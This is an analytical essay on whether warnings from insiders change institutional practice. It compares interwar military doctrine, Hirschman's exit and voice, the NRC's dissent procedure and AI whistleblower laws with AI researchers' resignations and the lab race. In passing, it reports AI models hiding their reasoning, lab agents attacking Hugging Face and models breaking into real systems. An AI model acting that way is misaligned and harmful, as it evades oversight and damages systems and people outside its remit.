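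Kier also lists occasions when France annoyed Britain, including its occupation of Germany's Ruhr region. She says there is no evidence that either government worried about the diplomatic effect of an offensive doctrine. Her example of French plans to draw the German army into Belgium is weaker. She counts the plans as a threat to British security and so a strange way to seek British approval, but the threat might also have given Britain a reason to fight, which Posen would expect France to want.

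Kier's theory has trouble explaining what happened after 1935, when France raised military service to two years. If short service had ruled out attack, longer service should have led the army to reconsider it, yet the doctrine stayed defensive. Kier could reply that the army still gained fewer men than it needed, because so few children had been born during the First World War, and that many reservists had trained for only a year. Perhaps a doctrine also lasts after the constraint that produced it is gone, once officers have built their training and careers around it.

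A third possibility is that the French army would have adopted methodical battle even with professional soldiers, because it believed that only very careful preparation could carry an attack through modern firepower. History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a review of Robert Doughty's book on French doctrine, emphasises this belief. The most useful new evidence would be a record of officers considering an attack by conscripts and explaining why they rejected it, whether because of training, British opinion or machine guns.

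On the whole, Kier explains the switch of 1929 better than Posen does, and the firepower argument probably explains much of the method.

### An army that copied its rival

Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986) studies the US Army in the 1950s, when it saw the Air Force taking its money and prestige. Neither account of France shows how an organisation responds to such a competitor. President Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which favoured the Air Force and its bombers. The Army lost money and men and had to show that it was still useful.

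The US Army reorganised for atomic war. Each new "pentomic" division had five battle groups, which could spread out so that one atomic bomb would not destroy them all. The Army also gave its divisions nuclear weapons. It abandoned the design in the early 1960s.

The Army's chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, believed that the country depended too much on nuclear retaliation, and after he retired he published a book saying so. Yet he had led the Army while it rebuilt itself around nuclear weapons. He could do this without changing his mind because the Army thought it would otherwise become irrelevant. Executives who warn about the AI race while taking part in it are in a similar position. They can accept the warning and still carry on if they think that being the only ones to act on it would leave them with no influence.

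The Army and the Air Force, however, answered to one president, who could have changed their budgets, whereas no single authority decides how fast all American and Chinese labs may develop AI.

### The careful lab at the frontier

Labs are constrained by competition with each other and with China. The cultural response is a belief that a careful lab must stay at the frontier, training models about as capable as anyone's. Leaders who hold this belief tend to think that either everyone slows down or nobody safely can. Axios found that executives and researchers increasingly described a race they could not safely slow by themselves, and asked governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

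A lab has other options, as the French army did. It could wait a fixed number of weeks between large training runs, limit how much its own researchers use its strongest model, or deliberately stay slightly behind the leader. It could also name a test result that would make it stop, regardless of what its rivals did. Some of these may be bad ideas, but a lab that agreed with the warning would want to explain why it had rejected them.

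The comparison with conscription is imperfect because French generals could not repeal the law of 1928, whereas each lab helps create the competition that constrains the others. When OpenAI and Anthropic each cite the other's progress as a reason to hurry, they are describing a real pressure that they partly cause.

Culture may also be the wrong explanation. A follower of Posen would say the labs are simply responding to powerful rivals, as weak states do. Some of Mills's sources suspect the motive is profit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

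One way to tell these explanations apart is to watch what a lab does when a rival slows down. If competition alone sets the pace, the rival's delay should make it easier for the lab to slow down too. In August 2026, with OpenAI already delaying its Astra model, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is only weak evidence that competition alone does not set the pace, because Anthropic gave a safety reason for continuing and may have been right about its safeguards. OpenAI's delay was also too short to remove the competitive pressure.

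Lab executives' sincerity is harder to judge than the French army's. The army's belief about reservists led it to a damaging mistake, but the belief that a careful lab must stay at the frontier is also good for business, so acting on it is weak evidence that executives mean it. They would give better evidence by being careful when that meant losing their place at the frontier.

### Is carrying on the right decision?

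The strongest argument for carrying on assumes the warning is right. If advanced AI is dangerous, who builds it matters a great deal. A careful lab that stops does not stop the others, and it loses customers, researchers and influence over future rules to companies that worry less. It also can no longer study the most dangerous behaviour, since the hidden reasoning that alarmed Mills's sources appeared in the most advanced models. Executives add that if the United States held back, China could overtake it, and medical and scientific advances would take longer.

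Some evidence suggests that others do step in when one lab holds back. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute over safety limits. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. Anthropic's refusal may have been right, but it didn't prevent the department from getting models elsewhere.

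The argument for staying in the race depends on how much a careful lab speeds up the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 20% if a careless lab is first to build a very powerful system and 10% if a careful one is. If staying in the race raises the careful lab's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, it lowers the overall risk by 3 points (30% of the 10-point difference). But the lab's presence also makes the others hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. If this adds more than 3 points to the risk, the lab has made matters worse by staying.

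Let *q* be the risk if a careless lab wins, *p* the risk if a careful lab wins, *d* how much carrying on raises the careful lab's chance of winning, and *h* the risk added by hurrying. Carrying on reduces the risk only if *d* × (*q* − *p*) is greater than *h*. Nobody has measured any of these, so people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about what to do.

The warnings that Mills reports are directly relevant to *p*. If researchers cannot control a model that is smarter than they are, a careful lab may do little better than a careless one, which weakens the case for wanting the careful lab to win. If the problem is fixable, as some of her sources believe, the careful lab could do much better. So an executive who says that the models are becoming too hard to control weakens one of the main arguments for building them first.

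Labs can also easily underestimate the hurry, because each sees its rivals' contribution to it more clearly than its own. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Their lab took safety more seriously, but it also added to the hurry by becoming another strong competitor. A lab's belief that it is the careful one helps little, since its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

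Some people who accept the racing argument plan to go fast now and stop when the models become too dangerous. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a post from 2023, explains why such a plan could fail even if everyone at the lab means well. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to give up a major project. During a pause, staff with nothing to do may keep improving the model or worry about losing their jobs, which makes managers reluctant to prepare for one. Researchers who disagree with the pause can take what they know to another company. The post concludes that a lab needs a concrete plan for stopping that its employees understand and support before they need it.

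The racing argument also needs a condition under which it would fail. Without one, it can't be proven wrong, because a rival will always exist somewhere. Hill and Gerras found the same fault in the theory about attackers "with high morale". A lab could fix this by stating how far ahead it would have to be, or how badly a model would have to do on a safety test, before it stopped. The argument is much stronger against stopping permanently and alone than against a delay of a few weeks, which might reduce a leading lab's influence very little.

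### What the labs have given up

Executives can easily make statements about safety, so the time and money a lab gives up are better evidence of how far it has acted on a warning. Little public information exists about what labs have given up. A safety index covered by Axios found that leaders' talk of existential risk had not yet led to quantitative safety plans. For the second time in a row, no company scored above a D in that area.

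OpenAI has given up some time on Astra and uses extra computing to monitor the model. Whether its newer requirements will require it to give up anything depends on how often they delay a release, and so far the company has said only that they could.

Anthropic has given up government business, which is probably the clearest sacrifice by either company, but it did so over how a customer would use its models, not how fast it would build them. Its delay to pre-training is closer to what the worried employees were asking for. Pre-training comes before anyone can use or release a model, so delaying it slows the increase in capability itself. Mills does not say how long the delay lasted.

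A lab that keeps a model to itself may give up less than it appears to. In August Anthropic described a stronger "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it and another advanced model heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so it had not cancelled a product for safety reasons.

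A lab that withholds a model loses sales but can still use the model to help build its successor. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web. Keeping the best models inside the lab would do little for employees who fear that models are improving too fast to control, as Anthropic concedes in its reply to Mills. To show that it had slowed down, a lab would have to publish how many weeks it had delayed training and whether it had used the same computers to train something else in the meantime.

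## Do mavericks and public resignations change practice?

An employee whose lab agrees with her warning but carries on as before can still take it to people outside. William Sims did this when he wrote to President Roosevelt about naval gunnery, and Barry Posen built part of his theory on such alliances between mavericks and civilian leaders. In Posen's theory, civilians usually know too little about fighting to intervene well on their own. A minister may suspect that the army has the wrong plan but need a maverick to tell him what to order instead.

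Stephen Rosen found in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that civilian leaders had little influence on the major military innovations of the twentieth century. An officer known as a maverick has usually lost the trust of the colleagues who would have to carry out his ideas, so a civilian who takes him on as an adviser gets someone the service ignores. Rosen expects change to come from respected senior officers. *Deviance and Innovation* (Drake and McClain, 2024) adds that armed forces can use their specialist knowledge to frustrate civilians, so reformers often win a nominal change that doesn't last.

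### Mitchell and the law he didn't ask for

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the deputy head of the US Army's Air Service, wanted an air force independent of the army and the navy. In July 1921 his bombers sank a captured German battleship, the Ostfriesland, off the coast of Virginia. The navy disputed what the test had proved, because the ship was anchored and undefended, but the sinking made Mitchell famous. He went on attacking his superiors in public. In 1925 the army declined to reappoint him, returned him to the rank of colonel and sent him to Texas.

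That September the navy's airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 men. Two days later Mitchell blamed this and other accidents on "incompetency, criminal negligence and almost treasonable administration of the national defense". The army court-martialled him and convicted him in December. It suspended him from duty for five years, but he resigned rather than serve the suspension.

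President Coolidge had responded to the outburst within about a week by appointing a board of inquiry under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board reported before the trial ended and rejected an independent air force. Congress mostly followed its advice. The Air Corps Act of July 1926 gave the army's fliers a new name, an assistant secretary of war to look after their interests and a five-year plan to reach 1,800 aircraft, but they remained part of the army until 1947.

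Mitchell almost certainly affected the timing. He had less influence on the content, because the board heard his evidence and preferred more moderate advice. A House committee had also been investigating military aviation since 1924, so Congress might well have passed some law without the court-martial. In Posen's account, mavericks give civilians expertise, but Mitchell mainly alarmed them, and they turned to others for a remedy. His campaign also helped some officers who disliked him. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau, could argue that if the navy neglected its aircraft, it might lose them to Mitchell's air force.

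### Fuller gives up his command

Colonel J.F.C. Fuller, who had planned British tank operations in the First World War, had a protector in General George Milne, the head of the British army. Milne made Fuller his military assistant in 1926, then offered him command of a new experimental force of tanks, armoured cars and motorised guns on Salisbury Plain. General James Mattis, whom Drake and McClain quote, later told American commanders that protecting mavericks was one of their main jobs.

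The post also included commanding an ordinary infantry brigade and running a garrison. Fuller thought these duties would leave him too little time for the experiment and asked for more help. The War Office refused, and in early 1927 he offered to resign from the army. Friends persuaded him to stay, but Colonel R.J. Collins, an infantry officer, got the command.

Basil Liddell Hart, a journalist and ally of Fuller's, then complained in the Daily Telegraph that the government had promised a force that didn't exist. His complaint may have hurried the War Office. The Experimental Mechanised Force trained in the summers of 1927 and 1928 and did well in exercises against conventional troops, but the army broke it up afterward.

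Fuller's books had influenced the officers who wanted such a force, but another tank officer, George Lindsay, had done much of the work of proposing it. Men who stayed in tank posts took the idea further. Charles Broad wrote a manual on armoured formations in 1929, and Percy Hobart took command of a permanent tank brigade in 1934. Fuller had given up the one job in which he could have run his own trials, like those Admiral Lockwood later ran on torpedoes. It's hard to say whether the force would have lasted longer under him. Collins was more cautious than Fuller, but Fuller would have had the same small budget and made enemies easily.

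Fuller's case supports Rosen on one point and complicates another. He did end up isolated, but largely by his own choice, while the head of the army was backing him.

### De Gaulle attaches tanks to the wrong army

Lieutenant Colonel Charles de Gaulle came closest to following Posen's model. In *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards a Professional Army", 1934), he proposed a force of 100,000 long-serving soldiers in six armoured divisions. The book sold badly, but it won over Paul Reynaud, a conservative politician who put the plan to parliament in March 1935. De Gaulle supplied Reynaud with the arguments and details, as mavericks are supposed to do in Posen's model.

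Parliament rejected the plan. The Left still distrusted professional soldiers, and the socialist leader Léon Blum attacked the proposal for that reason. The generals also opposed it. Some thought it would take the best men and equipment from the conscripts, and the war minister asked why France would go on the offensive after spending so much on fortifications.

France did acquire armoured divisions, but de Gaulle deserves little credit for them. General Weygand had begun converting cavalry into a light mechanised division before de Gaulle's book came out. The army approved heavier armoured divisions in principle in 1938 and formed the first in January 1940, after German tanks had helped to conquer Poland. Reynaud became prime minister that March and brought de Gaulle into the government in June, when France had nearly lost.

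De Gaulle may have set back his own cause by tying tanks to a professional army, because a left-wing deputy could have voted for the tanks alone but not for both. Someone who warns about an AI model can make the same mistake by tying the danger to a remedy that people in power already distrust. De Gaulle would have answered that conscripts could not do the job, and a researcher may likewise believe that no milder remedy would work.

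His failure is only a partial test of Posen's theory, which requires civilians who can overrule the army. Reynaud was out of office in 1935 and could only make speeches.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice facing dissenters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member or customer of a failing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Exit can alert managers to a problem, as when a shop's sales fall. But it can also remove the people whose complaints would have done the most good. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about service had moved their goods to the roads and stopped pressing the railways to improve.

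People who stay and complain can lose their influence too. Hirschman discusses officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman thought the threat of leaving makes a complaint stronger, and he regretted that so few of these officials had resigned in public.

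He also pointed out that people cannot fully leave some organisations. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in state schools, and so has good reason to keep pressing for those schools to improve. An AI researcher who thinks a lab may cause human extinction is in the same position, because resigning would not protect her. When she resigns publicly, she uses exit and voice together.

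### Leaving OpenAI

Anthropic's founders made a large-scale exit from OpenAI. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes that they cited concerns about governance when they left. No public record shows that OpenAI changed a rule in response, so as a direct warning, their departure may have got no further than an answer, the second step of uptake.

Those who left may have had more effect as competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Giving the reason solves one of the problems Hirschman identified with exit, which is that a manager who sees only that people are leaving may not know why.

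The best evidence for the claim is that OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. That would be a change at the third step, a written rule. But the British government had also been asking labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November, and Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing the claim. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

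Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 was much more public. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and both left that month. Leike wrote in a post that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that 6.1 million people viewed the post. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

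OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Eleven days after Leike's post, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its first members. The warning therefore reached the second step, and possibly the third if the resignations prompted the committee. But OpenAI was also starting to train a new model, which would have been a reason to create the committee anyway. Leike joined Anthropic the day OpenAI announced the committee.

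### The contract that OpenAI did change

The clearest success that month concerned OpenAI's contract for departing employees. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it asked them never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

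Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some with his signature. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

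This reached the fourth step, since OpenAI changed both its standard terms and how it treated people who had already signed. The fifth step is harder to judge from outside. Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI in 2026, has criticised the company severely, which is consistent with the change having lasted.

This was easier than changing how OpenAI trains models. Piper had documents, so the company could not dispute the facts for long. Current employees stood to lose their own money. The company could fix the problem with a letter, without delaying any product. The complaint did not concern any model, so it was not itself an internal safety warning, but the old terms had made such warnings expensive for anyone who left. Congress and state legislatures can also protect people who speak up, but OpenAI changed these terms without waiting for a new whistleblower law.

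### A letter from the head of safeguards research

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He had joined in 2023 and had led the Safeguards Research Team since it was formed. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had studied why models flatter users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases.

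His letter, which reached about a million people, said that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let principles truly govern actions. Anthropic must have received the warning, but it is hard to find evidence that the company did anything more with it. That same month, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause training, though nothing public connects the two events.

One explanation is that the letter made no specific request. A company can't easily act on a warning about the state of the world, and an outsider can't easily check whether it has. But a specific complaint may do no better. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to manipulate users. OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment.

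### Coxon's colleagues agree with him

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years on pre-training, mostly at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for only a few months. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value.

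Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, but these statements showed that the concern Coxon described inside the company was real.

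More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same for years, and he thinks the post drew such a reaction partly because it came when many Americans had turned against AI companies over their data centres. He also describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The number of views is therefore poor evidence that Coxon was right, and it doesn't measure whether labs changed their practice.

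Four days later Anthropic made a commitment that outsiders could check, promising independent evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). It followed through, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic used that power in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

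The access is a change of practice at the fourth step, but Coxon probably caused little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting to slow down, neither of which is the resignation: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Four days is also a short time to devise such a scheme, and Anthropic had already been working with METR for a year. The uproar may have affected when Anthropic announced the plan and how many people noticed.

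Coxon had asked for something else. He wrote that solving the problem might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the personal blog *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). But he ruled out halting training in his September essay, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The company therefore gave reasons for its response to Coxon's proposal but did not adopt it. The blog concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which is about right for the ban but ignores the evaluators.

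A public resignation may also have its effect in government rather than at the company. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon wasn't singling out Anthropic. Coxon thought competition kept any private company from developing AI safely, and wanted governments to act. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had reportedly been drafting it already.

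### Do the objectors leave, or do outsiders listen?

Hirschman's railway example suggests that if the most worried people keep leaving, a lab loses the employees most likely to object to its next decision. OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic, then Leike, then Coxon, who was attracted by Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon said that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them well. His account is consistent with worried people having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he is only one witness, and the two companies may have hired differently from the start.

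But Anthropic, where many of these people went, also kept training more capable models. Employing more objectors evidently isn't enough to stop a lab, so a lab that loses a few may lose less restraint than Hirschman's theory implies. It could lose smaller things, such as a tester who would have insisted on another week of testing.

On a more hopeful reading, a resignation alerts people who have power over the lab. The best evidence is Coolidge's board and OpenAI's contracts. In both cases, someone outside the chain of command forced a response that insiders had not obtained. But Coolidge chose his own remedy, and the politicians who reacted to Coxon had not agreed on one. Two months after the resignation, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of possible legislation.

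Employees who stayed had at least as much success that summer as those who resigned. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, who were hardly isolated. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, while they investigated models that had broken into real systems. The pauses were limited, since OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra on August 28. The break-ins may also have influenced executives more than the letter did. Even so, the evidence that the letter slowed training is stronger than the evidence for any resignation.

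This evidence suggests that public resignations attract attention fairly well but give the person resigning little control over what happens next. They seem to work best when that person has documents, or when respected colleagues who remain confirm the account. According to Posen's theory, somebody then has to keep helping the outsiders, because a senator who has read alarming posts still doesn't know what a lab should do differently.

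The public record probably makes quiet objections look weaker than they are. Terry Pierce, whom Drake and McClain cite, suggests that people who succeed in changing an armed force often disguise how disruptive the change is. Newspapers would never report on an engineer who did this at a lab, or on an objection that went unraised because the person who would have raised it had left. A lab could investigate both by counting the formal objections its staff made in the year before and the year after a prominent resignation, and recording how far each one got.

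## Do reporting channels and whistleblower laws help a warning take effect?

An employee may keep an objection to herself because she fears for her job or because she expects no answer. Whistleblower laws mostly address the fear, by forbidding employers to punish people who speak up. They do less to make anyone consider a warning and reply to it. A lab could protect an engineer's career and still file her report unread, as the US Navy's bureaus at first did with William Sims's reports.

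### Gamelin silences the officers

In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, the new head of the French army, closed a channel that officers had used to argue about doctrine. The historian Williamson Murray recounts that Gamelin made the high command the only authority on doctrine and required serving officers to get its approval before publishing a book or article or giving a lecture. André Beaufre, then a young staff officer, later recalled that his colleagues understood what this meant and kept quiet until 1940.

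The rule probably made France's defensive doctrine harder to correct as Germany built its armoured divisions, though it did not cause the doctrine, which the army had developed well before 1935. An officer could still write to his superiors, but he couldn't easily find out how many of his colleagues agreed with him, and his superiors did not have to reply. In January 1940 Charles de Gaulle privately sent a memorandum on mechanised warfare to about eighty generals and politicians, but it had little effect before Germany attacked in May.

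### How a nuclear regulator answers its own staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, does oblige its managers to answer. Its employees and contractors can file a Differing Professional Opinion, a formal objection to a position the agency has already adopted. A sister procedure, called non-concurrence, covers drafts. A directive from the NRC (2023) describes how the agency handles a Differing Professional Opinion:

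1. Submission. The employee, who should normally have tried an informal discussion first, explains what the agency's position is, why she disagrees, what could happen if the agency keeps it and what it should do instead.
2. Screening. A programme manager decides within about ten business days whether to accept the objection, and may bring the two sides together to settle it informally.
3. Panel. Normally three people review the objection, including one from a list the employee can supply. A senior official, usually from another office, chairs the panel. Its members agree a written summary of the issues with the employee and aim to report within 75 business days.
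4. Decision. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides within 30 business days and explains the reasons in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
5. Appeal. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Their decision is final.

Some of these rules would block the evasions that Hill and Gerras found in armed forces. The panel should ignore the employee's qualifications and motives, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning by discrediting its source. The agreed summary makes it harder to answer a different question from the one she asked. If the decision calls for further action, managers must set completion dates and keep her informed, so the procedure can lead to a change in practice as well as a written answer.

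The procedure's main weakness is that the person who decides usually runs the office that took the disputed position. The employee also nominates only one panel member, who will never be a majority, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out. Under such a procedure, the Bureau of Ordnance would have had to reply to Sims's first report, but it would also have made the decision, and Sims would have had to appeal to a higher authority.

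The procedure was also slow. The NRC aimed to decide within 135 business days, or more than six months, and sometimes took longer. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days. Staff who review an objection will now work on nothing else, and a screening tool will rank each objection by its importance for safety. The executive director, Mike King, said that many past objections had not been very significant and that the reviews would be just as thorough. The ranking could cause trouble, though, because the employee and her managers may disagree about how dangerous the problem is.

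### Did the objections change decisions?

Employees seldom file Differing Professional Opinions. The NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but did not say how many decisions favored the employee. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded objectors who had quit, and they may have been the least satisfied.

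Panels sometimes side with the objector. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns an employee's criticisms of how the agency had handled a plant's mistakes in packaging and shipping radioactive waste. The panel upheld some of the criticisms and rejected others. On one point, it said it could not understand why the agency's staff had found the plant's own review adequate. But a panel can only advise. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, headed its account of a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". NRC employees had objected to a decision about the plant, and the responsible director ruled 23 days after the panel reported.

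For the NRC's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) interviewed managers, staff and outsiders. They largely agreed that the agency would keep its formal procedures even if these never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable aim, but a hearing alone does not make a reactor safer. Harrison also notes that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle informally. The formal procedure may help with these if managers answer more carefully because they know an employee could file an objection.

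An appeal is less useful when the official who hears it has already taken a side. Better Government Association's *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings* describes a dispute over backup valves at two Exelon plants. NRC staff ordered the company to prove that the valves would work in an accident, but Exelon appealed to the NRC's executive director, Victor McCree, who overturned the order in 2016. The NRC said the issue had "minimal safety significance", and it may have been right. But an employee who filed a Differing Professional Opinion about the valves could have ended up appealing to McCree. Samuel Miranda, one of the engineers involved, petitioned the NRC after he retired, and it rejected his petition. According to the same investigation, an internal audit found that none of the 38 public petitions filed between 2013 and 2016 had led to a safety fix.

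### What objecting cost

The NRC prohibits retaliation, but many objectors believed they had suffered it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt left out of work activities, and a quarter thought managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The other survey, in which seven of nine objectors were satisfied, was much more favorable. The two surveys probably covered different procedures, and both groups were small.

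It is hard to prove that an objection caused a bad review. In a 2010 audit, the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several employees received lower ratings just after objecting, but could not establish that the objections were the reason. The audit is cited in the NRC's own study of reprisals, released with redactions in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study counted only about five reports of reprisal in three years. It suggests that employees may not complain because they expect disbelief, further retaliation, or an investigation by the managers they are complaining about.

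The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% by 2015. Even then, about a third believed that using the formal procedures harmed a person's career.

Before releasing the study, the NRC blacked out the objectors' survey answers because there were so few objectors that readers might have identified them. Small numbers also make anonymity hard to protect at AI labs. If only three people know that a biology test ran without a search tool, their managers can probably guess who reported it.

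### Whom California protects

Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has forbidden frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or to prevent those disclosures by contract. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented engineer who tests a model's knowledge of biology would probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, might not have. The definition also leaves out advisers whom the lab does not employ.

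The law protects a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not one who tells a journalist. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, summarises such a risk as one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage, but the statute requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

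A warning that a test was unrealistic might not meet that standard. It would be more likely to if the lab had promised realistic tests in its safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and an employee can report a violation. So when a lab replaces a firm rule with a vague one, it also reduces what its staff can safely report. California's older whistleblower law still protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers, but many warnings about AI don't allege that anyone has broken a law.

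SB 53 also creates a weak duty to respond. CalMatters reports that large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee monthly on the investigation and any action it takes. A lab could comply by telling the employee every month that it was still investigating. Unlike the NRC, it does not have to appoint a panel or hear an appeal.

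The requirement that officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of the reports and responses may be more useful. A director who reads them can ask questions that an employee cannot, but a summary could easily arrive after the release it concerns. Despite the title of *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

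### Europe and the bill in Congress

The European Union opened its reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to an AI company can use it to report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office, anonymously if they wish. Legal protection against retaliation comes from a separate law, the EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules from August 2, 2026. So employees could use the tool for about eight months before that protection applied.

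The European directive does more than SB 53 to require a response to a report. Whoever handles the report must normally tell the person who made it, within about three months, what they are doing about it and why. The directive also covers contractors and former employees, and it can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed to act. However, the report must concern a breach of the law, and a researcher working in San Francisco may find it difficult to rely on European employment protections.

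The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover employees and contractors in any role. It would protect reports of lawbreaking, security flaws and substantial dangers to the public, even when no specific rule forbids the danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and eventually sue. Like SB 53, the bill mainly protects the person who reports. It would not require a lab to respond to the warning.

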